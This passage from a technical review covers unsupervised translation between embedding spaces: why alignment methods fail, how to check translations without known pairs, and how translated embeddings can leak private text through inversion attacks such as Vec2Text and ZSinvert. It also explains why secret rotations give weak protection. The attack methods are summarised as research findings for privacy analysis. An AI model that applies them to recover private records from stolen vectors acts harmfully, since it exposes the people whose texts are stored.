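| Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7% | 39.2% |
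| Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Greek | 5.01 | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1% | 28.0% |

Across these seven pairs and Estonian–Finnish, Δ correlated strongly with MUSE's accuracy (magnitude 0.89), though eight language pairs are a small sample. Calculating Δ also requires known translations, so someone who has none can't use it to predict poor accuracy.

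The last column shows that usable maps existed for Greek, Estonian and Finnish. About one in ten MUSE runs also found a reasonable map for these languages, and VecMap later averaged 33% from English to Finnish. Δ therefore seems to be a better predictor of whether MUSE's search will succeed than of how good the best map is. Greek has a much higher Δ than Turkish, but did slightly better when the method started from identical spellings.

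Søgaard and colleagues suspected that grammar was the main difficulty. Finnish and Estonian have more than ten grammatical cases, which split each noun into many forms. A larger Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words did not help MUSE. Two years later, the same three researchers attributed more of the difficulty to small corpora and short training. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020), Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard found that English aligned better with Spanish, Arabic and Japanese when those languages' vectors came from more text and longer training. As a control, they trained one set of English vectors on the full Wikipedia and another on a sample, then mapped one to the other using known word pairs. Accuracy reached 100% only with samples of a million sentences for common words and five million for rarer ones. Many languages have smaller Wikipedias than that, so their vectors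 would be hard to align even without linguistic differences.

They also compared how well English maps to Spanish and to Basque while making the Spanish and Basque texts more alike. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks.

| Text used for Spanish and Basque | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of similar size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Samples on the same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
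| The same samples without inflections | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The gap narrowed by more than half, but only because Spanish got worse faster than Basque did. Size and topic explain just 0.048 of the original gap. Removing inflections, which are a feature of the languages themselves, accounts for another 0.114. Grammar therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text for Basque, but the opposite is true for Quechua. When Vulić and colleagues cut the Spanish text to the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, even Spanish, an easy language, became almost impossible to align. Its score fell from 0.572 to 0.037, slightly below the score for Quechua.

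### Different training algorithms

Translation can also fail when different algorithms produced the two models' vectors. In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) aligned English with English to rule out differences between languages. They used five algorithms to train word vectors on two separate samples of Wikipedia. MUSE matched more than 99% of words correctly when both sets of vectors came from the same algorithm, but it matched none in any of the ten combinations of different algorithms, even when both algorithms had used the same text.

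With 5,000 known pairs, a Procrustes map matched between 96.7% and 99.9% of words, so a rotation between the spaces did exist. Centring and normalising the vectors made no difference to MUSE. In the failed runs, the discriminator's loss dropped quickly and the map never recovered, so Hartmann and colleagues suggested that the search was stuck in a local optimum.

Grave and colleagues also aligned English vectors from two different algorithms, and they succeeded by using a better starting point, which supports that explanation. A difference in algorithm can therefore make a fragile search fail even when the two spaces can be aligned.

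MUSE can also fail on English and Spanish when the two sets of word vectors come from different training algorithms. Søgaard and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 82% to zero when they replaced Spanish vectors trained to predict the context from a word with vectors trained to predict a word from its context. Changing the size of the context window used in training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

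### Text about different subjects

"Resolution" probably has neighbours such as "assembly" and "vote" in United Nations documents, but "screen" and "pixel" on the web. If one model learns from the documents and the other from web pages, the word's position relative to the rest of the vocabulary will differ between the two models. Many words will differ in this way, and some will be missing from one model's vocabulary.

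Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors on Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences of each. MUSE worked when both languages used the same type of text, but its accuracy was close to zero whenever the types differed. Starting from identically spelled words still gave reasonable results in many of those cases, so part of the failure again came from the search.

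Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, measured the effect on whole sentences. Their system used VecMap to align words and short phrases, then trained a translation model on its own output. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Training text | From French | From Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Known sentence pairs from UN documents | 29.9 | 26.9 |
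| The same UN documents, pairing withheld | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in one language, English web pages | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Web pages in both languages | 22.4 | 13.8 |

Withholding the sentence pairs lowered the score by only two or three points, and using entirely different UN documents on each side lowered it by little more. But using UN documents on one side and web pages on the other made translation fail almost completely, though each type of text worked when used on both sides.

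The results also depended heavily on chance. When Marchisio and colleagues repeated the mixed French experiment ten times, five of the resulting dictionaries were less than 0.1% accurate and the other five were more than 15% accurate. A successful rerun of the whole system reached a BLEU score of 17.4 instead of 3.9. Repeating VecMap on the same vectors changed little, so the outcome depended mainly on random variation in training the vectors. Restarting the alignment may therefore not be enough for someone without pairs. They might need vectors from a new training run, which a thief with a copied database can't produce.

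### From Wikipedia to medical records

A translator can also fail when its two training sets match each other but differ from the text it later translates. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia passages and search queries, then applied it to 8,192 medical records without further training. The table shows some of the results.

| Direction | Same backbone? | Top-1, Wikipedia | Top-1, medical records | Mean rank, medical records |
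|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| GTE to E5 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.54 | 18 |
| Granite to GTR | No | 0.99 | 0.60 | 23 |
| Granite to GTE | No | 0.95 | 0.08 | 346 |
| E5 to GTR | No | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,030 |
| GTR to E5 | No | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1,414 |

Across the 14 directions between different backbones, median top-1 accuracy fell from 0.98 to about 0.13. A shared backbone helped, but only GTE and Stella kept perfect scores. Accuracy was much higher on tweets, with a median of 0.96, although there were only 800 candidates to choose from.

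Two things probably make vec2vec less accurate on medical records than on Wikipedia passages. First, it is a neural network, and its training doesn't ensure correct translation in parts of the embedding space it has never encountered. A rotation might do better there, since it applies the same transformation everywhere. Second, medical records resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so the same error in a translated vector ranks more wrong candidates above the right one. Even the worst translations kept some information, since their mean rank of 1,414 is much better than the 4,096 expected by chance.

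### Why the cosine stayed high

For GTR to E5, Jha and colleagues reported an average cosine similarity of 0.83 on Wikipedia text and 0.82 on medical records. The cosine barely changed, even though top-1 accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. On tweets, the cosine was lower, at 0.80, but the translator ranked the right tweet first 53% of the time.

This is possible because the vectors in such a space have a large part in common. Suppose every vector has length 1 and consists of a shared component of length 0.9 and an individual component perpendicular to it. The individual component then has length √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. If a translation has the right shared component, its cosine with the true target is

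cos = 0.81 + 0.19c

where c is the cosine between the two individual components. A translation whose individual component is unrelated to the target has c = 0 and still scores 0.81. With c = 0.1, it scores 0.83. A translator that returned only the shared direction, whatever the text, would score 0.90, higher than either, and would identify nothing.

The shared component also adds the same 0.81 to the translation's cosine with every candidate, so only the individual component determines which candidate is nearest. If all the texts are about one subject, the shared component is larger, and the cosine can stay high or rise while the correct candidate gets harder to identify.

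Subtracting the collection's average vector before computing cosines removes most of this effect. Dar measured mini-vec2vec this way, which is why its cosines looked modest even though its identification was nearly perfect. A raw cosine means little without the typical cosine between a translation and the wrong targets.

### Words with several meanings

The vector for a word with several meanings is roughly the average of the vectors for each meaning, weighted by how often each one occurs. Suppose the biological meaning of "cell" has the vector (1, 0) and the prison meaning has the vector (0, 1). In a corpus where 80% of uses are biological, the vector for "cell" is (0.8, 0.2). In a corpus where 80% of uses are about prisons, it is (0.2, 0.8). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, even if the two spaces are perfectly aligned and each meaning has the same vector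 in both.

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) tested this between images and words. They represented each concept by the average embedding of its images, fitted a Procrustes map to 70% of the concepts, and used it to translate the rest into a language model's space. They counted a translation as successful if a correct name was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 names. The table gives success rates for the best pair of models, the image classifier ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B.

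| Property of the name or concept | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings (1, 2–3, 4 or more) | 57.2% | 39.6% | 25.4% |
| Variety of the name's contexts in Wikipedia | 67.6% | 65.1% | 43.7% |
| Variety among the concept's images | 70.5% | 63.4% | 58.4% |
| Frequency of the name | 64.0% | 56.1% | 24.7% |

Using a larger language model barely helped with names that have many meanings. With the same image classifier, moving from BERT-Large to the much larger OPT-30B raised the success rate from 47% to 57% for names with one meaning, but only from 24% to 25% for names with four or more.

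In the last row, the rarest names did best, contrary to the results for rare word forms. Common words tend to have more meanings, which can make them harder to translate. This may explain much of the difference, though the experiment didn't separate the effect of frequency from that of multiple meanings. The rare names also included specific objects, such as "carabiner" and "royal palm", and the language models had learned from very large amounts of text. Rarity seems to hurt translation mainly when it leaves a model with too few examples of a word.

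Encoders of whole texts avoid part of this problem, because the surrounding sentence usually shows which meaning is intended. There is little recent evidence on how well translation preserves these distinctions between meanings. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) compares how language models represent "break", "cut", "run" and "play" in example sentences. It measures the overall shape of each set of vectors, which doesn't show whether a translation would match each use of "run" with the right meaning.

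### Abstract words

There is even less evidence about abstract words. Li and colleagues also tested adjectives and verbs, using a map fitted only to nouns. With ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 1,690 for 57% of adjectives and 61% of verbs, compared with less than 8% by chance. It was the single nearest word for fewer than 1% of adjectives and fewer than 1% of verbs. Fitting the map to all three kinds of word put the right word among the 100 nearest for 82% of a mixed test set.

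But every word in that test had at least 22 images, so the set favoured meanings that can be shown in a picture. Li and colleagues did not compare words by concreteness, and they left open whether some concepts can't be aligned by a linear map at all. In the tests by Søgaard and colleagues, MUSE translated 66% of English verbs into Spanish correctly, compared with 81% of nouns and 86% of adjectives. Those figures don't show whether abstract words are harder to translate, because many verbs are concrete and many nouns are abstract.

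Abstract words may still be harder to translate because their contexts vary more, even if abstractness itself isn't a problem. People can point to a carabiner, and photographs and descriptions of one will mostly agree, but the embedding neighbours of "justice" depend much more on who is writing and about what.

### Specialised and contested terms

Specialised terms are often rare but not necessarily hard to translate. If both models were trained on enough text that uses a term in one fixed sense, it may behave more like "carabiner" than like "run", which has many senses. The greater risk is that a map fitted to general text has never been tested on the subject, as with vec2vec and the medical records. High accuracy on common words or Wikipedia passages is little evidence that a map will translate such terms well.

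Contested terms are harder. Suppose one group mostly uses "fair" to mean equal treatment and another to mean equal outcomes. Models trained on their writings could place the word differently for the same reason as "cell", even if both groups understand both meanings. A low cosine after translation could reflect a real difference in usage, a noisy vector or a bad map. A high raw cosine could come from the component that all vectors share.

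The type of map also affects whether a difference in usage remains visible after translation. A rotation can't move "fair" without moving every other word, so the difference may still show. A more flexible map, fitted with "fair" as a known pair, could move one group's vector for the word onto the other's, so the two would appear to match even though the groups use the word differently.

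## How can a translation be checked when no true pairs are known?

Without true pairs, a user can't calculate the accuracy figures that researchers report for unpaired translation. The user can detect many failed searches from indirect signs, such as how close the translations land to real vectors or whether repeated runs agree, but can still miss a wrong translation that preserves the structure of the spaces as well as the right one does. Ruling that out requires outside information, and a few hundred trusted pairs are often enough.

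### Choosing the best run with pairs

The published vec2vec translators are the best of several training runs, because only about one run in five succeeded in a test with unrelated encoders. At that rate, someone who trained five translators and could recognise the best would have a 67% chance of getting a good one.

Two or three true pairs are normally enough to tell a successful run from a failed one, because a successful run usually ranks the true match first among thousands of candidates and a failed run almost never does. Those pairs play no part in training, but using them to choose a run more than triples the chance of success, so a method that depends on such a choice is not fully unsupervised. The same applies to a method whose settings are chosen by comparing accuracies measured with labels, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues did for HGA in one experiment.

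Schnaus and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over all runs, using the same settings in every experiment, and selecting nothing on validation data. They did this for brain scans too, where an earlier benchmark had reported the best run. The specialised method from that benchmark had an average FOSCTTM of 0.035, and GeoWarP had 0.033. The specialised method's standard deviation was 0.041, larger than its average, so the average doesn't reliably predict the result of a single run.

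A user can't tell from an average, even an accurately reported one, whether their own run worked. Schnaus and colleagues write that there is currently no reliable way to determine from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align. CKA predicts success fairly well, but computing it requires known pairs.

### How close do translations land to real vectors?

Conneau and colleagues needed a way to choose settings for MUSE and decide when to stop training without a dictionary. They translated the 10,000 most frequent source words, found each one's best match by CSLS, and averaged the cosines between the translated vectors and their matches. This average tracked translation accuracy better than optimal transport distances did.

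If the average cosine between translations and their nearest real vectors is low, the map has missed the target cloud, but a high average shows only that translations land near some real vector. When Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of medical records from GTR to E5, the average cosine with the true vector was 0.82. The nearest vector is at least as close as the true one, so the average cosine with the nearest vector must also have been at least 0.82, even though nearly all of those nearest vectors belonged to the wrong record.

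HGA's objective J is a similar score that counts all pairs of source and target vectors, not just nearest neighbours. To test whether J identifies good maps, Narayanaswamy and colleagues collected maps from many runs on CIFAR-10 and recomputed J for each at several widths σ. At a width of about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, J correlated strongly with stitching accuracy among the high-scoring maps. At larger widths, accurate maps always had a high J, but so did some inaccurate ones, so J at those widths can only be used to rule maps out.

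Choosing by J also gave stable results. Narayanaswamy and colleagues repeated the procedure of 50 restarts three times per dataset, and the standard deviation of the accuracies was at most one percentage point. They conclude that it is possible to verify alignments and keep trying until one is good.

This is compatible with the less optimistic claim by Schnaus and colleagues, which is about something different. J can rank maps between the same two spaces when a good one is among them. But its value alone can't show whether a map between a new pair of spaces is good, because J also depends on how tightly the vectors cluster. The evidence comes from image classifiers with the same architecture and training data, which are unusually easy to align. And the best-scoring map can be wrong, as it was when Kawakita and colleagues matched the colour judgements of people with typical vision to those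 of colour-blind people.

A similar score can flag individual items that have no counterpart. For each target vector, Narayanaswamy and colleagues averaged its closeness to all the translated source vectors. When the source model was a digit classifier trained without zeros, images of zeros scored far lower than other digits. They also compared DINOv2, trained on images alone, with CLIP's image encoder, trained on captioned images. Banners, pennants, scoreboards and tags were among the lowest-scoring concepts, perhaps because CLIP represents the writing on them differently. Minivans also scored low, so the score is only a rough guide. It is still a useful warning because a nearest-neighbour search returns a match for every item, even those without a counterpart.

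### Do independent runs agree?

Another check is to run the method twice from different random starts and compare the translations. If failed searches produce different translations, two runs that agree have probably both succeeded. In 768 dimensions, two unrelated rotations send the same vector in nearly perpendicular directions, so accidental agreement is very unlikely. If a method succeeds one time in five, ten runs will include at least two successes 62% of the time.

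Runs can also share an error, which comparing them would not reveal. Dar found that different runs of mini-vec2vec reached almost exactly the same average cosine similarity to the true targets after the main refinement, even when their starting maps had differed noticeably. But a further correction based on clusters usually raised the similarity by about 0.01. Dar suspects that the main refinement introduces a systematic bias.

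This bias was small, but shared errors can be much worse. In Marchisio and colleagues' tests on mismatched texts, rerunning VecMap on the same word vectors changed the results little, so repeated runs could produce the same useless dictionary. Agreement between two different methods is more convincing, as is a result that holds after the encoders are retrained.

### Does a loop of three models close?

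With three encoders, A, B and C, one can find the maps from A to B, B to C and C to A separately, then apply them in turn to a vector from A. If all three maps are right, the result should be close to the original vector. Correct maps seem to chain well, as Cheng and colleagues found with rotations fitted to known pairs.

A single wrong map normally keeps the loop from closing, but two wrong maps can cancel each other's errors. Suppose three models each arrange the same four concepts in a rectangle of the same shape, so that any two of the rectangles can be matched perfectly in four ways. If each of the three maps picks one of the four matchings at random, there are 64 possible combinations. The loop closes in 16 of them, but all three maps are right in only one.

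The test is much stronger when errors are rare and independent. If each map is right 90% of the time and is otherwise one of the three wrong matchings, chosen at random, then all three maps are right in about 99% of the cases where the loop closes. But the errors may not be independent. If model C places some concepts so oddly that swapping them gives the best fit, the maps into and out of C will probably both make that swap, and the loop will still close because the second swap undoes the first. The loop also closes, even if the maps are wrong, when all three pass through one shared latent space and each model's map into that space is the exact inverse of its map out.

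### Why a perfect round trip proves little

Cycle consistency is the same test with two models. Jha and colleagues describe it as an unsupervised substitute for known pairs, and vec2vec includes it in training. It detects maps that lose information, because if a map sends two different texts to the same vector, no return map can separate them.

When the translation is a rotation and the return map is its reverse, even a wrong translation passes the round-trip test, because the return map always undoes it. Fitting the two directions separately makes the test informative, because it then checks whether two runs agree.

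More flexible translators have a blind spot too. Let F be a correct map from the source space to the target space and G its inverse. Let S be a symmetry of the target space, meaning a rotation or reflection that leaves the cloud of target vectors as a whole unchanged while moving individual vectors. Define the swapped maps

F′ = S ∘ F and G′ = G ∘ S⁻¹

A round trip from a source vector x gives

G′(F′(x)) = G(S⁻¹(S(F(x)))) = G(F(x)) = x

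and one from a target vector y gives

F′(G′(y)) = S(F(G(S⁻¹(y)))) = S(S⁻¹(y)) = y

The cycle error is zero in both directions. The translated vectors match the target distribution exactly, because F produces that distribution and S leaves it unchanged. S also preserves lengths and angles, so all similarities between translated vectors stay the same.

For four concepts at the corners of a rectangle, S could be the reflection that swaps left and right. The cycle error is then zero, but the top-1 accuracy is also zero because every concept is matched to the wrong one.

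None of vec2vec's losses can detect this swap if its networks are flexible enough. Adding S after the second encoder's output adapter and S⁻¹ before its input adapter applies the swap to both translations. Reconstruction remains as accurate, and the discriminators receive the same distributions in the latent space and in the encoders' own spaces. The average nearest-neighbour cosine and HGA's J don't change either, since they depend only on the two clouds.

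Comparing runs can reveal an exact symmetry, because different runs should settle on different swaps and produce maps that score equally well but disagree. A near-symmetry is more dangerous, because small differences between the models can make one wrong swap fit best. Every good search will then find that swap, and the runs will agree.

### When is plausible output evidence of a correct translation?

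This problem is harder in research on animal communication, because nobody has a dictionary of whale calls, and whales and people presumably talk about different things. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when the plausibility of the output is enough to identify the right translator. They define the right translation as the one given by an imagined mermaid who is fluent in both languages, and a translator's error as the share of source texts that it translates differently from her.

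Their method needs a set of candidate translators and a prior, which is a model of how plausible each English text would be as a translation. A language model could supply it. From source texts x₁ to xₘ, the method picks the translator f that makes the outputs most plausible overall:

minimise Σᵢ log(1 / ρ(f(xᵢ)))

where ρ(y) is the plausibility of text y. The two collections don't have to cover the same subjects. Correct translations only have to be plausible English, while wrong translators must sooner or later produce something implausible.

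A wrong word can seem plausible in one sentence but make a longer text less probable. In an example scored with GPT-3, one whale says it has just returned from the reef, where there were many sea turtles. Changing "reef" to "ocean basin" hardly affects the probability of the first paragraph. Making the change throughout lowers the whole text's probability from about 10⁻²² to 10⁻²⁵, presumably because sea turtles don't live in deep ocean basins.

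Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two simplified languages. In one, each sentence states a relation between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". The source language has r things, the target language has n, and each thing takes part in d relations on average. The agreement α is 1 if the two languages report the same relations among the things they share, and 0 if their relations are unconnected. With 99% probability, the error is at most of the order of

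log n / (α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n / m)

More source text shrinks only the second term. Even unlimited text leaves some errors, because different things can have the same pattern of relations, as in a symmetric space. Doubling the number of relations per thing halves the first term, and halving the agreement quadruples it. In simulations with up to ten things, source languages with more things were indeed easier to translate.

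The other model assumes no grammar. Some fraction α of texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", is nonsense in both languages and never occurs. The error is then at most of the order of

log|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |T| the number of texts in the source language. A simple translator for a rich language is the easiest to identify. This fits the success of rotations, which are far simpler than the collections of embeddings they translate.

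Both results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that its translations never have zero probability. Neither accounts for the computing time needed to find the best candidate. The bounds also don't certify any particular translator, because they depend on how much the two languages have in common, which a user can't measure without a translation. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

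### Testing translations by shuffling them

Fluency is weak evidence of accuracy when the translator is a language model, because such models can invent whole passages. *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) shows three fluent English versions of one passage in Santali, a language of India. One is about a religion, one about a railway line, and one about children and wild animals. Without a reference translation, a reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell which is genuine.

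Their test, ShufflEval, uses the order of the text:

1. Split the source into segments, such as the turns in a conversation or the paragraphs of an article.
2. Translate each segment separately, so that the translator can't make up a story that runs through all of them.
3. Ask a judge whether the translated segments make more sense in their original order or shuffled.

For a translation T with k segments, the loss is the share of shuffled orders that the judge prefers:

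loss = (1 / (k! − 1)) Σ ρ(T, T_π)

The sum runs over every order π except the original. Here ρ is 1 if the judge rates the shuffled version T_π more plausible than the original, and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 minus the loss. Unrelated inventions should score about 0.5, because their original order is no better than any other.

Paradise and colleagues had 15 OpenAI language models translate Wikipedia articles from languages with little text, as well as ten artificial languages that GPT-5 had created. GPT-5 also judged the results, comparing the original order with ten random ones. It saw each pair twice, with the options reversed, in case it favoured whichever came first. The scores correlated highly with ratings that GPT-4 gave after seeing a reference translation. This is good evidence that the test can rank translators of human-like text, but nobody has been able to confirm that it works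 on animals, because no reference translations exist for them.

The test assumes that order matters in the source. If cows only repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translator will score 0.5. A high score also doesn't prove that every word is right. If a translator swapped the names of two whales throughout, the story would probably make just as much sense in order.

Paradise and colleagues also bound how well one can choose a translator this way. Given m recordings and |F| candidates, the candidate with the lowest average loss is, with 99% probability, within

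√((10 + 2 ln|F|) / m)

of the best possible loss. If describing a translator takes 1,000 bits and there are a million recordings, the gap is at most about 0.04. But the bound is on the loss, so it guarantees accuracy only to the extent that the shuffling test measures accuracy.

To apply the test to embeddings, the judge would have to read text recovered from the translated vectors. A database may record the order of a document's passages, but the similarities between successive passages can't show whether a rotation is correct, because every rotation leaves them unchanged.

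### What a small audit can establish

A few trusted pairs provide the outside information that these signals lack. Draw n items at random from the material that the translator will handle, embed each with both encoders, and count how often the translation picks the wrong match. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

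(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trusted pairs, all translated correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no errors in 300 pairs supports an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. The bound rises to about 1.6% with one error and 2.1% with two.

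Coarse translations rarely put the true match first, so they need a different check. For each pair, one can record the fraction of candidates that lie closer than the true match. The average of these fractions over the pairs estimates FOSCTTM. With 20 pairs, a random map would average 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06. GeoWarP's average of 0.154 between images and captions is more than five standard errors lower, so 20 pairs are enough to distinguish a typical success from chance.

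The pairs used to check a translation must not have been used to fit the map or choose the training run. If someone tries 50 maps on the same 300 pairs and keeps one that makes no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate rises from about 1% to ln(50/0.05)/300, or about 2.3%. The sample must also match the intended use. Testing vec2vec only on Wikipedia passages would have missed its failure on medical records. Whether a match counts as correct also depends on the list of candidates, because picking the right text from 100 is easier than from 8,192. Both parties must also embed the items honestly.

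Finally, the bound applies only to the average item, so a particular term chosen in advance could still be mistranslated. Suppose a translator translates 10,000 terms and gets only "consent" wrong. Its error rate is 0.01%, and a random sample of 300 terms has a 97% chance of missing "consent". To check that term, one would have to sample many different uses of it, including borderline cases, and compare how the two models represent them.

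## What can translated embeddings reveal about private text?

Translated embeddings can reveal what a private text is about, and sometimes details such as names or diagnoses, but published tests have not recovered exact wording from them. Attackers who can run the original encoder can recover many short texts word for word. Most defences that keep a database searchable also preserve the geometry that translation depends on.

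### Recovering text from an embedding

Embedding inversion means recovering a text, or facts about it, from its embedding. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, though not their order. They could also identify a text's author after seeing 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each candidate and, to a lesser extent, tell whether a text had been part of the encoder's training data.

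Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated inversion as a search. Given an embedding u and the encoder M that produced it, they looked for the text x that maximises

cos(M(x), u)

Vec2Text uses a language model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings to guess the text behind an embedding u. It embeds the guess, compares the result with u, revises the text and repeats. In tests on 32-token passages (tokens are words or word fragments) embedded by GTR, the first guess was never exactly right, but 50 rounds of revision, with several candidate texts kept at each round, recovered 92% of the passages exactly.

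Short texts are much easier to recover exactly than longer ones. From an OpenAI encoder's embeddings, Vec2Text exactly recovered 61% of texts about 32 tokens long, but only 8% of texts about 81 tokens long. Partial recovery can still do harm. From embeddings of the first 32 tokens of clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the texts exactly, but 89% of patients' full names. The names were invented and inserted for the test.

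Newer commercial encoders are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text for only five rounds on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47% of health-related prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 32% from Mistral's encoder. For general prompts, the figures were 25% and 19%. The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow a set form, such as "What are the symptoms of…".

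Vec2Text needs a new inversion model for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed that requirement with a method called ZSinvert. A general language model proposes ways to continue a text, and the search keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. Further rounds search among paraphrases of the best result. A correction model trained on one encoder's output then improves the wording, including for other encoders. Inverting one embedding took about 90 seconds. The results were closer to paraphrases than copies. For example, the reconstruction of a passage about paying $450 to remove a 45-foot tree kept both numbers but used different words.

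ZSinvert still has to embed every candidate text with the original encoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it compares require either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings.

### What unpaired translation adds

Unpaired translation removes both requirements. After translating stolen vectors into the space of an encoder they can run, thieves can invert the translations with ZSinvert or compare them with the embeddings of labels such as "diabetes" or "merger".

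A thief with a list of candidate texts can also check whether any of them are in the database, by embedding them with the known encoder and finding the nearest one to each translated vector. Top-1 accuracy measures success at this task, and mini-vec2vec's scores are at least 0.96 among 8,192 Wikipedia passages. This is a serious leak for anyone whose database overlaps with texts the thief already has. The thief could read the exact wording from the list without inverting any vectors.

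### What leaked in the vec2vec tests

To test what translated embeddings reveal, Jha and colleagues used vec2vec, their adversarial translator, to translate the embeddings of 8,192 medical records. They compared each translated embedding with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one of the ten nearest descriptions applied to the patient. The ideal baseline used true embeddings of the records and descriptions from a single encoder.

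| Encoders | Translated | Untranslated | Ideal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different backbones (14 directions) | 9% to 36%, median 19% | 3% to 20%, median 9% | 76% to 100% |
| Same backbone (6 directions) | 36% to 90% | 40% to 98% | 96% to 100% |

The highest success rate, 90%, came from translating Stella to GTE, which share a backbone. In all six directions between encoders with a shared backbone, an attacker would have done better with the untranslated vectors. Between unrelated encoders, translation roughly doubled the median success rate, but it remained far below the ideal. vec2vec was trained on Wikipedia, and its translations of medical records were often poor.

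Tweets were closer to the translator's training data. The nearest of 19 topic labels was correct for 24% to 38% of translated tweets, compared with 24% to 34% for the ideal baseline. Translation therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, but the labelling method was weak even with true embeddings.

Jha and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on translated embeddings of 50 tweets and 50 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. For the best pairs of encoders, the reconstructions leaked information about 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets, including names, dates, financial information and lunch orders. For example, ZSinvert reconstructed an email about an expense report awaiting approval as a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement".

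These percentages depend on a lenient criterion. Jha and colleagues showed GPT-4o each original text with its reconstruction and asked a yes-or-no question, whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, so a correct topic was enough. They report no control in which the model compared an email with the reconstruction of a different one, although two business emails often have something in common. The sample was also small enough that 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%, and picking the best pair of encoders pushes the figure up.

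Zhang and colleagues had asked GPT-4 the same question about Enron emails that they inverted with full access to the encoder. It answered yes for 82% to 92% of the emails, depending on the encoder. The emails recovered from the encoder with the 92% rate had the lowest word overlap with the originals, an F1 score of 22 out of 100. The encoder with the highest overlap, 64, had a rate of 86%. The yes-or-no answers are therefore a poor measure of how much of a text leaked.

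Revealing only the topic of a private text can still do damage. Someone with a million stolen vectors could use rough translations to find the few hundred whose texts are about layoffs or a lawsuit. A translator more accurate than vec2vec would probably reveal more, at least about texts that resemble its training data.

### Why a secret rotation gives little protection

A database owner could keep the encoder secret, or multiply every embedding u by a secret rotation R and store v = Ru. Search still works if the owner rotates each query in the same way. But suppose Q is the rotation that would translate the original vectors into a known space. Then

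(QRᵀ)v = QRᵀRu = Qu

so QRᵀ translates the protected vectors equally well. It is also a rotation, and a method that starts from the similarities within each space can find it as easily as it could have found Q. To a thief, a rotated encoder is just another unknown encoder. If the thief guesses which encoder the owner used, the problem is easier than ordinary translation, because the two spaces differ by an exact rotation.

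An attacker who knows some pairs can fit the rotation directly. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tests this on embeddings compressed to 192 dimensions. With 10 known pairs, the attacker matched 0.5% of protected vectors to the right document among 10,000. This rose to 72% with 50 pairs and 100% with 100 pairs. In a separate test, 100 pairs were enough to find the exact source paragraph among 100,500 candidates 99.8% of the time.

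In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) attacked three published schemes that protect embeddings with secret transformations while keeping them searchable. With 200 to 400 pairs, they could undo each transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the original top ten search results. An insider could collect such pairs by working with the database host. Increasing the embeddings from 384 to 1,024 dimensions hardly changed the number of pairs required, probably because 90% of the variation lay in only 159 to 291 directions.

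Two of the schemes were designed to keep groups of users out of one another's documents, and all three did so in normal use. But a host with no pairs could tell almost perfectly which documents belonged to the same group by clustering the stored vectors.

Kurilenko tried to slow such attacks by giving each cluster of documents its own secret rotation, so that an attacker can't use pairs from one cluster to learn another's rotation. Part of every embedding stays unrotated for a first, coarse search. For an attacker without the key, the word overlap between reconstructed and original texts fell from 0.67 to 0.24. An attacker with eight pairs regained much of the lost overlap when the unrotated part was large.

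### What defences cost in search quality

The table compares defences by their effect on search. Recall@10 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first ten results. nDCG@10 scores the ranking of those ten results from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Effect on search | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
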